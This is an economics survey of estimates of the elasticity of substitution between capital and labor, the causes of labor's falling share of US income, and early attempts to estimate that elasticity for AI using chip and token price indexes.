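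A place might have high wages because its plants use unusual technology, which would bias the comparison. Oberfield and Raval therefore also use wage differences with other causes, such as people accepting lower pay to live in a pleasant climate. These estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.6, close to the 0.3 to 0.5 from the simple comparison.

The value for a whole industry is higher than the value for a typical plant. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage over plants that rely on labor, and customers shift toward their products. In the simplest version of the model,

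aggregate σ = (1 − χ) × (plant σ) + χ × η.

Here η measures how strongly customers switch between plants' products when prices change. The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. It is 0 if capital has the same share of costs in every plant, and 1 if each plant uses only capital or only labor.

In 1987, for example, the average plant σ was about 0.44 and χ was about 0.1. The value that replaces η once the model includes purchased materials was 2.9. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.69, close to the 0.68 that Oberfield and Raval report for the average industry. Including shifts between industries brings σ for all manufacturing to 0.72 in 1987, and it fell to 0.54 by 2007. Substitution between capital and labor thus became slightly harder in US manufacturing, whereas Piketty had argued that it becomes easier over time.

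If χ is 1, no plant substitutes capital for labor, and the aggregate σ equals η. The task model has the same structure, with the across-task elasticity in place of η.

More variation between plants can therefore raise σ for the economy even if no plant becomes more flexible. Raval reports that the same method gives a σ of 1.1 for Indian manufacturing. That calculation uses the US plant and demand elasticities, so the whole difference from the US estimate comes from the greater variation between Indian plants. An estimate for one plant, industry or country may not apply to another.

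### How long firms have to adjust

A firm that has just bought machines may keep them for years even if prices change. Oberfield and Raval follow individual plants over time and find a σ of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. The comparison between places also captures long-run behavior because local wage differences last; the correlation between local wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93. Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick examined long-run changes in the cost of capital across US industries. According to Raval, the σ they found was much higher than in the short run but still only 0.40 to 0.65.

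Over longer periods, inventors may also respond to wages. When wages rise in only one city, its plants choose among existing machines, but a rise everywhere gives companies more reason to develop new ones. In Oberfield and Raval's model, this response moves σ closer to 1 but not past it. That result concerns inventions prompted by changes in wages and the cost of capital, so it does not rule out a larger change if AI learns to do the tasks that still need people.

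### Correcting for publication bias

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. When each study counts equally, the average is 0.9, close to the σ of 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use for convenience. Gechert and colleagues argue that this average is too high because researchers are less likely to publish low estimates.

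Imprecise data can produce estimates of σ that are too low or too high. A researcher who gets a negative σ will probably try another method, because a negative value makes little economic sense, but a σ of 2 does not look obviously wrong. If researchers discard many of the low estimates and keep the high ones, the published average rises.

Without such selection, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the true value, so the average estimate should not depend on precision. But in the published studies, less precise estimates tend to be larger. Gechert and colleagues use this relationship to calculate what the average would be if the estimates were perfectly precise, and get about 0.5. Four other correction methods give values between 0.43 and 0.55.

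The estimates also vary with the method. Those based on how firms choose capital average 0.4, while those based on how firms choose labor average about twice that. Gechert and colleagues prefer studies that use information on the choice of capital and compare industries instead of countries. Giving those studies more weight lowers the average to 0.3, with an upper confidence limit of 0.6.

The correction to 0.5 is more persuasive than the further reduction to 0.3, which depends on what Gechert and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective judgment about which methods are best. They prefer methods that compare industries, which already counts against the design Karabarbounis and Neiman used, so the 0.3 is not independent evidence against the estimate of 1.25.

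Gechert and colleagues also find that assumptions about technical change have little systematic effect on the estimates. This is surprising because the same assumptions moved Raval's estimate from 1.9 to 0.56. Both results can be correct, since Raval used one data set and the meta-analysis measures an average effect across many. But averaging studies cannot remove an error that most of them share, so the identification problem remains.

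### Different values for different workers

A single σ for the whole economy leaves out differences between workers, which can be large. In 2000, Krusell, Ohanian, Ríos-Rull and Violante studied skilled workers' extra pay using a model in which equipment and skilled labor have their own elasticity of substitution. If equipment complements skilled workers and replaces others, cheaper equipment widens the pay gap between them.

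Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, estimate σ for separate occupations. They divided 24 types of equipment and software among 327 US occupations, using descriptions of the tools that workers need, and examined how spending on equipment and labor changed with their relative cost between 1984 and 2015. The average σ is 1.5 in low- and middle-skill occupations and 0.81 in high-skill ones. For the economy as a whole, it is 0.88. Because these estimates rely on changes over time, they too depend on separating the effect of prices from that of biased technical change.

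Even when σ is above 1, cheaper equipment increases an occupation's employment if η is larger than σ, by the rule from the first section. Caunedo and colleagues estimate the elasticity between the outputs of different occupations, which serves as η here, at 1.34. In their estimates, cheaper equipment increases demand for managers, professionals, technicians, mechanics and low-skill service workers, among others. It reduces demand for machine operators and for precision production, sales and administrative workers.

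Differences in σ between occupations account for most of the movement of workers in the model. Cheaper equipment moves 2.9 percentage points of employment across occupations, close to the 3.0 points observed between 1984 and 2015. If σ were the same in every occupation, it would move only 0.5 points. Particular occupations can therefore lose many jobs even when the average σ is below 1. The σ for high-skill occupations reflects the tools of those decades and may be different for AI that can do more of these workers' tasks.

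### Software and other kinds of capital

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, separates information and communications technology (ICT) from other capital. ICT here means software, computers and communications equipment. The data cover 9 industries, including manufacturing, retail, finance and professional services, in 11 European countries and the United States for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. For each industry and period, the study relates changes in each input's share of costs to changes in input prices.

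The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.54 when all capital is combined into one input. It is 0.82 between ICT and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software alone and all other inputs.

With more than two inputs, a single σ no longer describes each pair. If software gets cheaper, a firm may change its use of buildings and research as well as labor, and a change in wages may set off a different adjustment. Bontadini and colleagues therefore use the Morishima elasticity, which depends on which price changes. For inputs i and j, it is

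M = (percentage change in i/j) ÷ (percentage change in the price of j), with output and all other prices constant.

For example, if ICT becomes 1% cheaper, firms use about 0.58% more ICT and 0.02% less labor. ICT use rises by about 0.6% relative to labor, so the Morishima elasticity is about 0.6. Since the price falls by 1%, ICT spending falls by about 0.4% relative to spending on labor. In general, when an input gets cheaper, spending on it falls relative to spending on another input if this elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

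The table gives M for every pair of inputs. Each column shows the input whose price changes, and each row shows the input compared with it. "Other intangibles" are assets without physical form, apart from software.

| Input compared | ICT price changes | Price of other physical capital changes | Price of other intangibles changes | Wage changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | – | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
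| Other physical capital | 0.61 | – | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Other intangibles | 0.65 | 0.61 | – | 0.55 |
| Labor | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.75 | – |

All the values are below 1, but the draft's tables give no standard errors, so it is unclear how strongly the data rule out values above 1. There are at most 216 observations, from 12 countries, 9 industries and two periods.

Bontadini and colleagues use the estimates to simulate how each input's share of costs would change over 40 years. They compare the price trends of 2011–2019 with two scenarios in which ICT prices fall much faster.

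| | Prices as in 2011–2019 | Much cheaper ICT | Much cheaper ICT and other intangibles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT price, change per year | −0.6% | −10% | −20% |
| Price of other physical capital, change per year | +2.2% | +2.2% | +2.2% |
| Price of other intangibles, change per year | +1.9% | +1.9% | −10% |
| Wages, change per year | +1.8% | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Labor's share of costs | falls slightly | rises | rises more |

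When ICT prices fall by 10% a year in the simulation, ICT's share of costs drops to zero within 30 years and labor's share rises. The direction of this result is more informative than the date, because the simulated ICT share falls by the same number of percentage points each year when prices fall steadily, and so must eventually reach zero. In a CES function with σ between 0 and 1, the share would shrink but never reach zero.

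The estimates may also be too low for AI. Bontadini and colleagues leave out the information and communications industry, partly because substitution may work differently where firms make software. They also think estimates of σ are biased downward because official statistics count much cloud computing spending as a running cost instead of investment and miss some improvements in quality.

The data also do not describe individual tasks, so the estimates mix the elasticity within tasks with the elasticity across tasks. The low estimates are consistent with bottleneck tasks but cannot prove that bottlenecks cause them.

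Bottlenecks also depend on how firms decide which tasks a product needs, who does them and how they fit together, and AI could change that. Companies sometimes find a very different arrangement, as Amazon did in retail. Bontadini and colleagues warn that the Morishima elasticities could rise above 1 if AI takes over work that now needs human judgment, in which case cheaper ICT would reduce labor's share. If AI mainly makes intangible assets cheaper and people are still needed to work with them, they expect the simulations to remain a reasonable guide to the direction of change, though perhaps not its size.

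## Explanations for labor's falling share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, put labor's share of U.S. nonfarm business output at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the quarterly series began in 1947. The decline does not by itself show that machines have become good substitutes for people. Most of it came before generative AI, and only one of the seven main explanations for it requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, to be above 1.

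### What the figures measure

A September 30 revision of the national accounts has since raised labor's share for the second quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release puts the third-quarter share at 53.0%, again the lowest in the series. The release's indexes of labor costs and prices imply shares of about 53.4% for the second quarter, 54.6% for 2023 and 56.5% for 2017.

Labor's share of income held between 60% and 65% from World War II until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), an account of a speech by Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr. It had therefore fallen at least 5 percentage points by 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and fell about 1.6 points afterwards. The fall began long before generative AI. Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and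 Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates it to the 1980s.

A broader measure compares employees' pay and benefits with gross domestic income, the total income earned from the country's production. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article says 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, but the share in 1929 was also below half, at 49.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. The bureau's more recent figures show the share falling from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025. More than half of that drop came between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only a few weeks before the end of 2022.

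The two measures cover different parts of the economy. Nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP, leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and the housing services homeowners provide to themselves. Gross domestic income includes all of these. The measures also treat the self-employed differently. A shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes such owners earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector and counts that amount as labor income. The broader measure counts only employees' pay, which is one reason it is lower.

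Price changes can also move labor's share from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.0% and productivity at 2.1%, but the price of business output rose at 7.0%. Because prices rose faster than pay, the share would have fallen even if productivity had not grown.

### Why a falling share does not reveal σ

When firms charge more than their products cost to make, part of income is profit over and above the normal return on capital. Labor's share of income is then

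labor share = (labor's share of costs) ÷ (price ÷ cost).

Labor's share of costs depends on σ, on the wage relative to the cost of capital, and on a/b, the usefulness of machines relative to labor. Suppose labor starts with 60% of income, prices equal costs, and capital becomes a third cheaper relative to the wage. The table applies the CES spending rule from the first section.

| σ | Usefulness of machines relative to labor (a/b) | Price above cost | New labor share |
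|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | unchanged | 0% | 55% |
| 0.5 | unchanged | 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times as high | 0% | 55% |
| 0.5 | unchanged | 18% | 55% |

A fall in labor's share from 60% to 55% could result from cheaper capital if σ is 1.5, or from automation or higher profit margins if σ is 0.5, so the share alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A steady share doesn't prove that σ is low either, because in the task model labor's share can hold steady, or even rise, until automation is almost complete.

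Autor and Kausik estimate that the US elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) was 0.92 for 1954–2019, with a standard error of 0.017. Labor's share of income fell over that period. If σ was below 1, something other than cheaper or more plentiful capital must have lowered the share.

### Cheaper capital

Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute roughly half of the global decline in labor's share to cheaper investment goods. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) above 1. They estimated 1.25, but most studies find a σ below 1. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, also find only limited support for the explanation in US data.

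### Automation of tasks

Automation raises a/b, so it can lower labor's share at any σ. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) looked for this effect in French manufacturing. Of 55,390 firms, 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. In those firms, labor's share fell and productivity rose. They also hired more people because they won customers from competitors, and those competitors cut jobs. A study of the adopters alone would therefore have found that robots increase employment.

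Robots are only one kind of automation, and researchers have no direct record of most others. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore infer automation from labor's share of income. They take the change in labor's share in each US industry, subtract the part that wages and capital costs can explain at an assumed elasticity of substitution (σ), and treat the remaining declines as work moving to machines. By this measure, automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and new tasks for people offset nearly all of it. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half. The main objection is that this method also counts anything else that lowers an industry's labor share, such as higher profit margins, as automation.

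### Offshoring

Suppose a company adds $60 of value in assembly, of which $50 goes to wages, and $40 in making components, of which $20 goes to wages. Labor's share is 70%. If the company moves assembly abroad and keeps making components at home, labor's share of its domestic output drops to 50%. The company now has more machines per domestic worker, as it would if machines had replaced people, but the assembly jobs have gone to foreign workers. The drop is therefore not evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

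Elsby and colleagues compared US industries and found that labor's share fell more where competition from imports grew more. If the same relationship holds for the whole economy, imports account for 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point fall in the share of income paid as wages and salaries over about 25 years. However, the comparison covers a limited number of industries, and imports may have grown most in industries that were also automating. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share also fell in China, India and Mexico, which offshoring cannot easily explain because those countries received the work.

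### Superstar firms

Labor's share of income can fall even if each firm's labor share stays the same. Suppose the leading firms in an industry pay 40% of their value added to workers and the rest pay 65%. If the leaders grow from 20% to 40% of the industry's value added, labor's share in the industry falls from 60% to 55%.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines US census records of companies since 1982. Most of the decline in labor's share came from sales moving to firms with low labor shares, while labor's share at the average firm changed little. The decline was largest in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

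These findings show where the decline happened, but not why the leading firms grew. Customers may have moved to them because cheaper capital let capital-intensive firms cut their prices. If so, the shift is part of σ for the whole economy, as in Oberfield and Raval's formula for combining plants. If the leading firms grew because the internet made it easier to compare sellers, or because trade opened larger markets, the shift is not evidence about σ.

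### Rising markups

A markup is the percentage by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup of listed US companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. If labor's share of costs stayed the same, this rise would reduce labor's share of income by a quarter, for example from 60% to 45%, which is far more than the actual decline.

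Part of the estimated markup probably pays for overheads such as marketing and management, which the basic calculation leaves out of production costs. *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (Traina 2018) includes them and finds that markups rise only modestly.

*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about market power using a different method. Barkai multiplies the value of US companies' capital by the return investors require, and counts what remains after wages and this return as pure profit. Since the mid-1980s, labor's share and capital's share have both fallen while pure profit has grown. If machines had simply replaced workers, capital's share should have risen.

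The calculation depends on the required return, which nobody observes directly. Interest rates fell over the same decades, which lowers the estimated return and so raises estimated profit. In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019), Karabarbounis and Neiman apply the same method to earlier decades and find that profits were at least as large in the 1960s and 1970s, which a steady rise in market power would not produce. They think the method more likely misjudges the cost of capital. Higher markups lower labor's share whatever σ is, so if Barkai is right, we can infer little about substitution from the decline.

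### Weaker bargaining power

About a third of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in the 1950s, compared with about 6% today. Stansbury and Summers (2020) argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that workers have lost much of their ability to claim a share of company profits. They use the higher wages of union members and of people in large firms and high-paying industries to estimate how much more workers earned than they could have elsewhere. This extra pay fell from about 12% of nonfinancial companies' net output in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s.

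The implications of weaker unions for σ depend on how firms respond to cheaper labor. If a union and a firm bargain over pay and staffing together, a weaker union shifts income from wages to profits whatever σ is. But if the firm chooses its staffing after the wage is set, it uses more labor as the wage falls. Labor's share then falls only if σ is below 1, and rises if σ is above 1.

Elsby and colleagues compared industries and found the evidence on unions inconclusive. This comparison can miss part of unions' effect, however, because strong unions may also raise pay in non-union firms and industries.

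### How accounting rules affect the share

Some of the decline may reflect how statisticians classify income. Suppose a firm sells $1,000 of services, pays $600 in wages and keeps $400, and that $100 of the wages go to engineers who write software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, labor's share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, it adds $100 to output, which is counted as income for the firm's owners. Labor's share is then $600 of $1,100, or about 55%.

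US national accounts began counting software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, with earlier years revised to match. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) finds that this change accounts for the entire decline in the US labor share. The change is reasonable because software and research last for years. But it assigns all the extra income to capital, although some of it may go to employees, for instance as company shares. The finding also does not explain why firms now invest so much more in software and research. Possible reasons include cheaper computing and automation.

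Housing contributes to the decline in some measures of labor's share. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) finds that the long-run rise in capital's share after depreciation comes from housing. Owner-occupied housing has no employees, so labor's share of total income falls when that housing becomes more valuable. The nonfarm business measure excludes owner-occupied housing, so such housing cannot explain that measure's record low.

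Business owners' pay is harder to classify. Many American owners who work in their own firms can take their earnings as either salary or profit, and tax changes since 1986 have favored profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share to owners' pay that appears as profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also has to estimate the pay of the self-employed, and Elsby and colleagues trace about a third of the fall they studied in the published labor share to that estimate.

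A reclassification changes labor's measured share of income without changing how any firm produces. If researchers mistake it for a real shift from labor to capital, their estimates of σ will be wrong.

### Why the estimates do not add up

Taken at face value, the studies imply that imports explain about 85% of the decline, the treatment of software and research explains all of it, cheaper investment goods explain half and owners' pay explains a third. These add up to more than two and a half times the decline, before counting automation, markups or unions. The studies cover different periods and sectors, but those differences do not eliminate the excess. In their literature review, *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) conclude that the studies together explain the decline many times over.

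The explanations for labor's falling share of income overlap. A retailer might use cheap computers to automate its warehouses, win customers from smaller shops and then raise its markups. Researchers could then attribute the same fall in labor's share to automation, the growth of superstar firms or higher markups. Cheap computing would be the underlying cause, and the other three would be the ways it reduced labor's share.

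Grossman and Oberfield also warn against using differences between industries or countries to explain a national trend. Such comparisons can show that labor's share fell more in industries that automated more, but not how automation affected the whole economy, because workers and customers move between industries and wages change everywhere. In the French study, robot adopters gained jobs at their competitors' expense, so extrapolating their result to the whole economy would give the wrong answer. It is therefore hard to say how much each cause contributed to the decline, though several may have.

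### The AI investment boom

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI use has caused the latest record low in labor's share of income. He attributes recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and restrained hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). In his view, AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in a few large companies.

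The timing of productivity growth does not show which explanation is right. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but the strongest recent year was 2024, at 3.2%, well after ChatGPT appeared. National figures cannot separate the effects of AI, other software and cautious hiring. Daco's view is consistent with Barr's assessment that AI has displaced relatively few workers so far.

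AI can also lower labor's share before it replaces any labor. Paul Krugman argues in the October 2026 essay *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that investment in data centers crowds out investment that uses more labor. Crowding out usually happens because heavy borrowing for one purpose raises interest rates for other borrowers, making projects such as new homes unprofitable.

Labor's share of income can fall even if machines don't take over any worker's job, whatever the size of σ. Suppose an economy earns $1,000, of which workers receive $550, or 55%. Home building accounts for $50 of the total, including $40 in wages. If the money spent on home building goes to imported servers instead and the builders find no other work, income falls to $950 and wages to $510, so labor's share drops to 53.7%.

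Parts of this pattern are visible in the United States. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures cited by Roytburg. An imported server counts as investment but is then subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) also describes booming AI investment, much of it spent on imports, alongside weak housing investment.

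But housing could be weak for other reasons. Oil prices pushed up inflation in 2026, and interest rates might have been high without any data centers. Data centers also employ builders and factory workers, and Roytburg reports that they keep construction and manufacturing busy. Overall private demand was not weak either. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Crowding out may therefore explain some of the fall in labor's share since 2023, but it cannot explain the larger fall before the boom. Once the data centers are running, their effect on labor's share will depend on how readily customers use their services in place of people.

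### Falling share, rising wages

Autor and Kausik, who proved that a lower labor share can raise wages, estimate that when automation lowers labor's share in the United States by 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%, output per hour rises by about 3.4% and the average wage by about 2.4%. By their calculation, the declining share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In eleven other rich countries, labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this slowed wage growth.

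These numbers are less reliable than the theorem behind them because the formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. A lower labor share raises US wages if capital is measured in dollars, but reduces them if capital is measured in thousands of dollars with the same σ, because the logarithm turns negative. The unit matters because the calculation changes labor's share while holding overall productivity fixed, and what counts as fixed productivity depends on the unit.

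Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If market power lowers labor's share, they expect wages to fall, because firms take a larger share of income without producing more. Market power may explain some of the recent decline. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose by 17.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the September release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But average pay has not fallen so far. Hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while labor's share dropped by almost a percentage point.

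## First estimates of the elasticity for AI itself

The national accounts group AI with other software and computers, so they do not show how much AI businesses use or what they pay for it. Economists have begun to estimate σ for AI from chip prices, engineering costs and visits to AI websites. The first estimates range from about 0.6 to above 1, but they cover different pairs of inputs, and only the engineering estimate compares AI directly with labor.

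### Why an estimate needs a price for AI

The elasticity σ measures a response to prices, so researchers can't estimate it without knowing how far AI's price has fallen. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) compares firms' spending on AI with their spending on online freelancers, for example, but a ratio of dollars does not yield σ without the change in prices. For small changes, and with a/b constant, the CES spending rule gives

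σ = 1 + (percentage change in the ratio of AI spending to wages) ÷ (percentage change in w/p).

Since p is the price of a given amount of work, it must reflect improvements in quality. Suppose AI's price halves relative to the wage, but official statistics miss part of the quality improvement and record a fall of only 30%. The table applies the same rule, using logarithms because the changes are large.

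| Ratio of AI spending to wages | σ from the true price | σ from the recorded price |
|---|---|---|
| rises by 50% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| falls by 20% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Missed quality improvements push estimates of σ further from 1. The estimates are therefore too low, as Bontadini and colleagues expect, only if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, they are too high and make AI look like a better substitute than it is.

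### A price index for AI models

Developers of language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI released between March 2023 and March 2026. For each model, they averaged the price of the tokens a user sends and the price of the tokens the model produces, which gives $45 per million tokens for GPT-4 at its launch. They then divided this average by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge.

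Token prices fell by an estimated 24.5% a year (95% confidence interval from a 46% fall to a 6% rise). Adjusted for capability, they fell by an estimated 38.5% a year (95% confidence interval from a 56% fall to a 14% fall).

Dividing the price by the score assumes that a model with a 10% higher score does 10% more work. But the capabilities index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale. Adding 100 points to every score would preserve the gaps between models, yet the adjusted price would fall more slowly. The adjustment also treats every gain in capability as a price cut. Some gains change a/b instead, and an estimate based on the index would attribute the extra spending they cause to σ.

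The trend also depends on which models it includes. It leaves out DeepSeek R1, which cost $1.37 per million tokens in January 2025, about 3% of GPT-4's launch price. Bontadini and colleagues regard that price as a new competitor's attempt to enter the market, but it was still a price customers could pay. On the other hand, reasoning models produce many more tokens per task than earlier models, so the price of a finished task may fall less than the price of a token. For AI agents, Bontadini and colleagues suggest measuring the price of a completed task instead. Some companies already charge this way, such as Salesforce, which sells its customer-service agent by the conversation.

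### An estimate from US national data

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, estimates σ for the whole US economy. It adds AI to the model of equipment and skilled labor that Krusell and co-authors introduced in 2000. The production function is nested, meaning it combines inputs in steps, each with its own elasticity.

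| Step | Inputs combined | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | College-educated workers and equipment | 0.24 |
| 2 | The composite from step 1 and AI capital | 0.89 |
| 3 | The bundle from step 2 and workers without a degree | 2.7 |

Buildings enter separately, with a σ of 1. If X is the composite of college-educated workers and equipment, and K is AI capital, the second step is

bundle = [μX^λ + (1 − μ)K^λ]^(1/λ), where σ = 1/(1 − λ).

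The weight on AI, 1 − μ, is 2.4%, which is AI's share of the bundle's income at the sample average. The estimate of λ is −0.118, which gives a σ of 0.89, so AI and the composite are weak gross complements. If AI's price halved relative to the composite's, spending on AI would fall by about 7% relative to spending on the composite.

Luduvice and Pinheiro also construct a price index for AI chips. They relate the launch prices of about 50 chips to speed, memory and power use, and treat the remaining differences between years as changes in price. By this measure, the price of a chip of given quality fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or 27% a year. The index covers only hardware, so it excludes gains from better models running on the same chips.

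To measure AI capital, they add each year's investment to the existing stock and subtract 15.6% for depreciation. They also divide investment by the chip price index, so a dollar invested in 2024 counts as almost three dollars at 2019 prices. The stock grows from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, still less than 5% of the value of US business structures.

The investment figures, from Stanford University's AI Index, count money going into AI companies through acquisitions, share sales and private funding. Buying an existing company creates no new capital, and start-ups spend much of their funding on salaries. But the figures leave out chips that large technology companies buy with their own profits. The $625 billion is therefore a poor measure of the level of AI capital, though it is a rough guide to its growth.

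Because the series for that stock is too short, Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate the σ of 0.89 using US investment in all computers and related equipment as a stand-in for AI capital. They use the chip price index only as an instrument, a variable that helps separate the effect of prices from other influences. The data run from 1963 to 2024, but two conditions that identify the role of AI apply only from 2013 and have eleven usable years, ending in 2023. Few businesses had used generative AI for long by then.

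### How much the 0.89 can support

The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91, but it treats some of the model's other parameters as known. To allow for more of the uncertainty, Luduvice and Pinheiro re-estimated the model on 500 resampled versions of the data, which widened the interval to 0.76 to 0.95. The upper end coincides with a limit they set, because they excluded values of σ between about 0.95 and 1.05 for numerical reasons.

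All 500 estimates of σ were below 1, but each search started below 1 and did not directly explore higher values. A separate check gives better evidence. It fixed σ at values from 0.67 to 2 and compared how well the model fitted the original data. The fit was best at about 0.9 and substantially worse at values above 1.

The larger doubt is whether the estimate describes AI at all. Luduvice and Pinheiro get a σ between 0.89 and 0.92 when they count computers as AI capital from 1995, 2000 or 2005 instead of 2013, and they present this as a sign that the result is robust. But there was no generative AI in 1995, so the similar values suggest that the estimate mostly reflects how firms use computers in general.

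The composite also includes equipment such as machinery and vehicles. College-educated workers receive about two-thirds of its income, and the rest goes to equipment. Luduvice and Pinheiro do not estimate a separate elasticity between AI and workers without a degree. In their model, AI can replace these workers only as part of the high-skill bundle, although many clerks and call-center workers have no degree and do work that AI can do.

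AI's effect on college-educated workers depends on AI's weight as well as on σ, so an accurate estimate of σ would not be enough to predict it. In the model, halving AI's price raises these workers' pay from 1.82 to 1.85 times that of other workers, and raises output by 1.0%. Doubling AI's weight, which could represent AI taking over more tasks, lowers the pay ratio to 1.73 and reduces output by 1.9%. Output falls because the higher weight makes the economy rely more on an input it has little of. In a task model, firms would not automate the extra tasks until doing so was profitable.

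Luduvice and Pinheiro conclude that the available data give little support to the idea that AI broadly replaces high-skill labor. The data fit that conclusion for computers up to 2023, but they are weak evidence about AI models that can do whole projects on their own.

### Chips in one industry, work in another

When a law firm subscribes to an AI service, the national accounts usually record the subscription as a running cost of the law firm and the chips that run the service as an investment by a cloud company. This can hide substitution in the industries that use AI.

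Suppose a firm spends $100 on AI software it owns and $1,000 on wages. AI's price then halves relative to the wage, and the firm adds $100 of AI subscriptions while its wage bill stays the same. AI spending has doubled relative to wages, so σ is 2. If statisticians count only the software the firm owns as capital, they would see no change in the ratio and estimate a σ of 1.

Bontadini and colleagues find that the share of US income going to digital capital has risen sharply since 2017, mostly in the industries that produce software, with a modest rise elsewhere. When they add the other industries' payments for cloud services, the share in those industries is noticeably higher. This adjustment shows that official figures understate the use of digital capital, but it doesn't show how much of the missing part is AI, because the data cannot separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing.

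The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts will only partly fix this. Long-term contracts that give a firm dedicated hardware can now count as that firm's investment. But most businesses that build on AI models pay by the token, which still counts as a running cost.

An economy-wide estimate such as Luduvice and Pinheiro's avoids part of the problem because it counts chips wherever they are, but it mostly reflects the decisions of the few companies that buy them. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, compared with $72 billion for AI software and services. Cloud companies and AI developers buy chips to train future models and meet demand they expect later. The ratio of chips to workers can therefore rise long before any customer replaces a worker, or stay low in industries where customers have already done so.

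### Deriving σ from the costs of computer vision

Engineering estimates avoid these accounting problems by calculating when AI would be cheaper than a person. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to computer vision. A firm that automates a vision task usually pays a fixed cost to adapt a model to the task and a running cost each time it uses the model. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, the cost of adaptation is high enough to keep many businesses from using AI that already works elsewhere.

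For example, suppose adapting a system to find defects in a product costs $50,000. Each inspection then costs 10 cents in computing, compared with 50 cents for a human inspector, so the system pays for itself after 125,000 inspections. If the price of computing halves, and the costs of adaptation and of each automated inspection halve with it, the system pays for itself after about 56,000 inspections. A factory that makes 100,000 inspections would then switch.

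Lashkari and colleagues estimate the costs from an experiment that measured how vision models' accuracy improves with more training. They match their model to US firms' use of computer vision in 2023 and assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. In their projection, 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, have automated vision tasks by 2035. The share of workers is higher because large firms can spread the fixed cost over more work. Differences in scale explain about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people.

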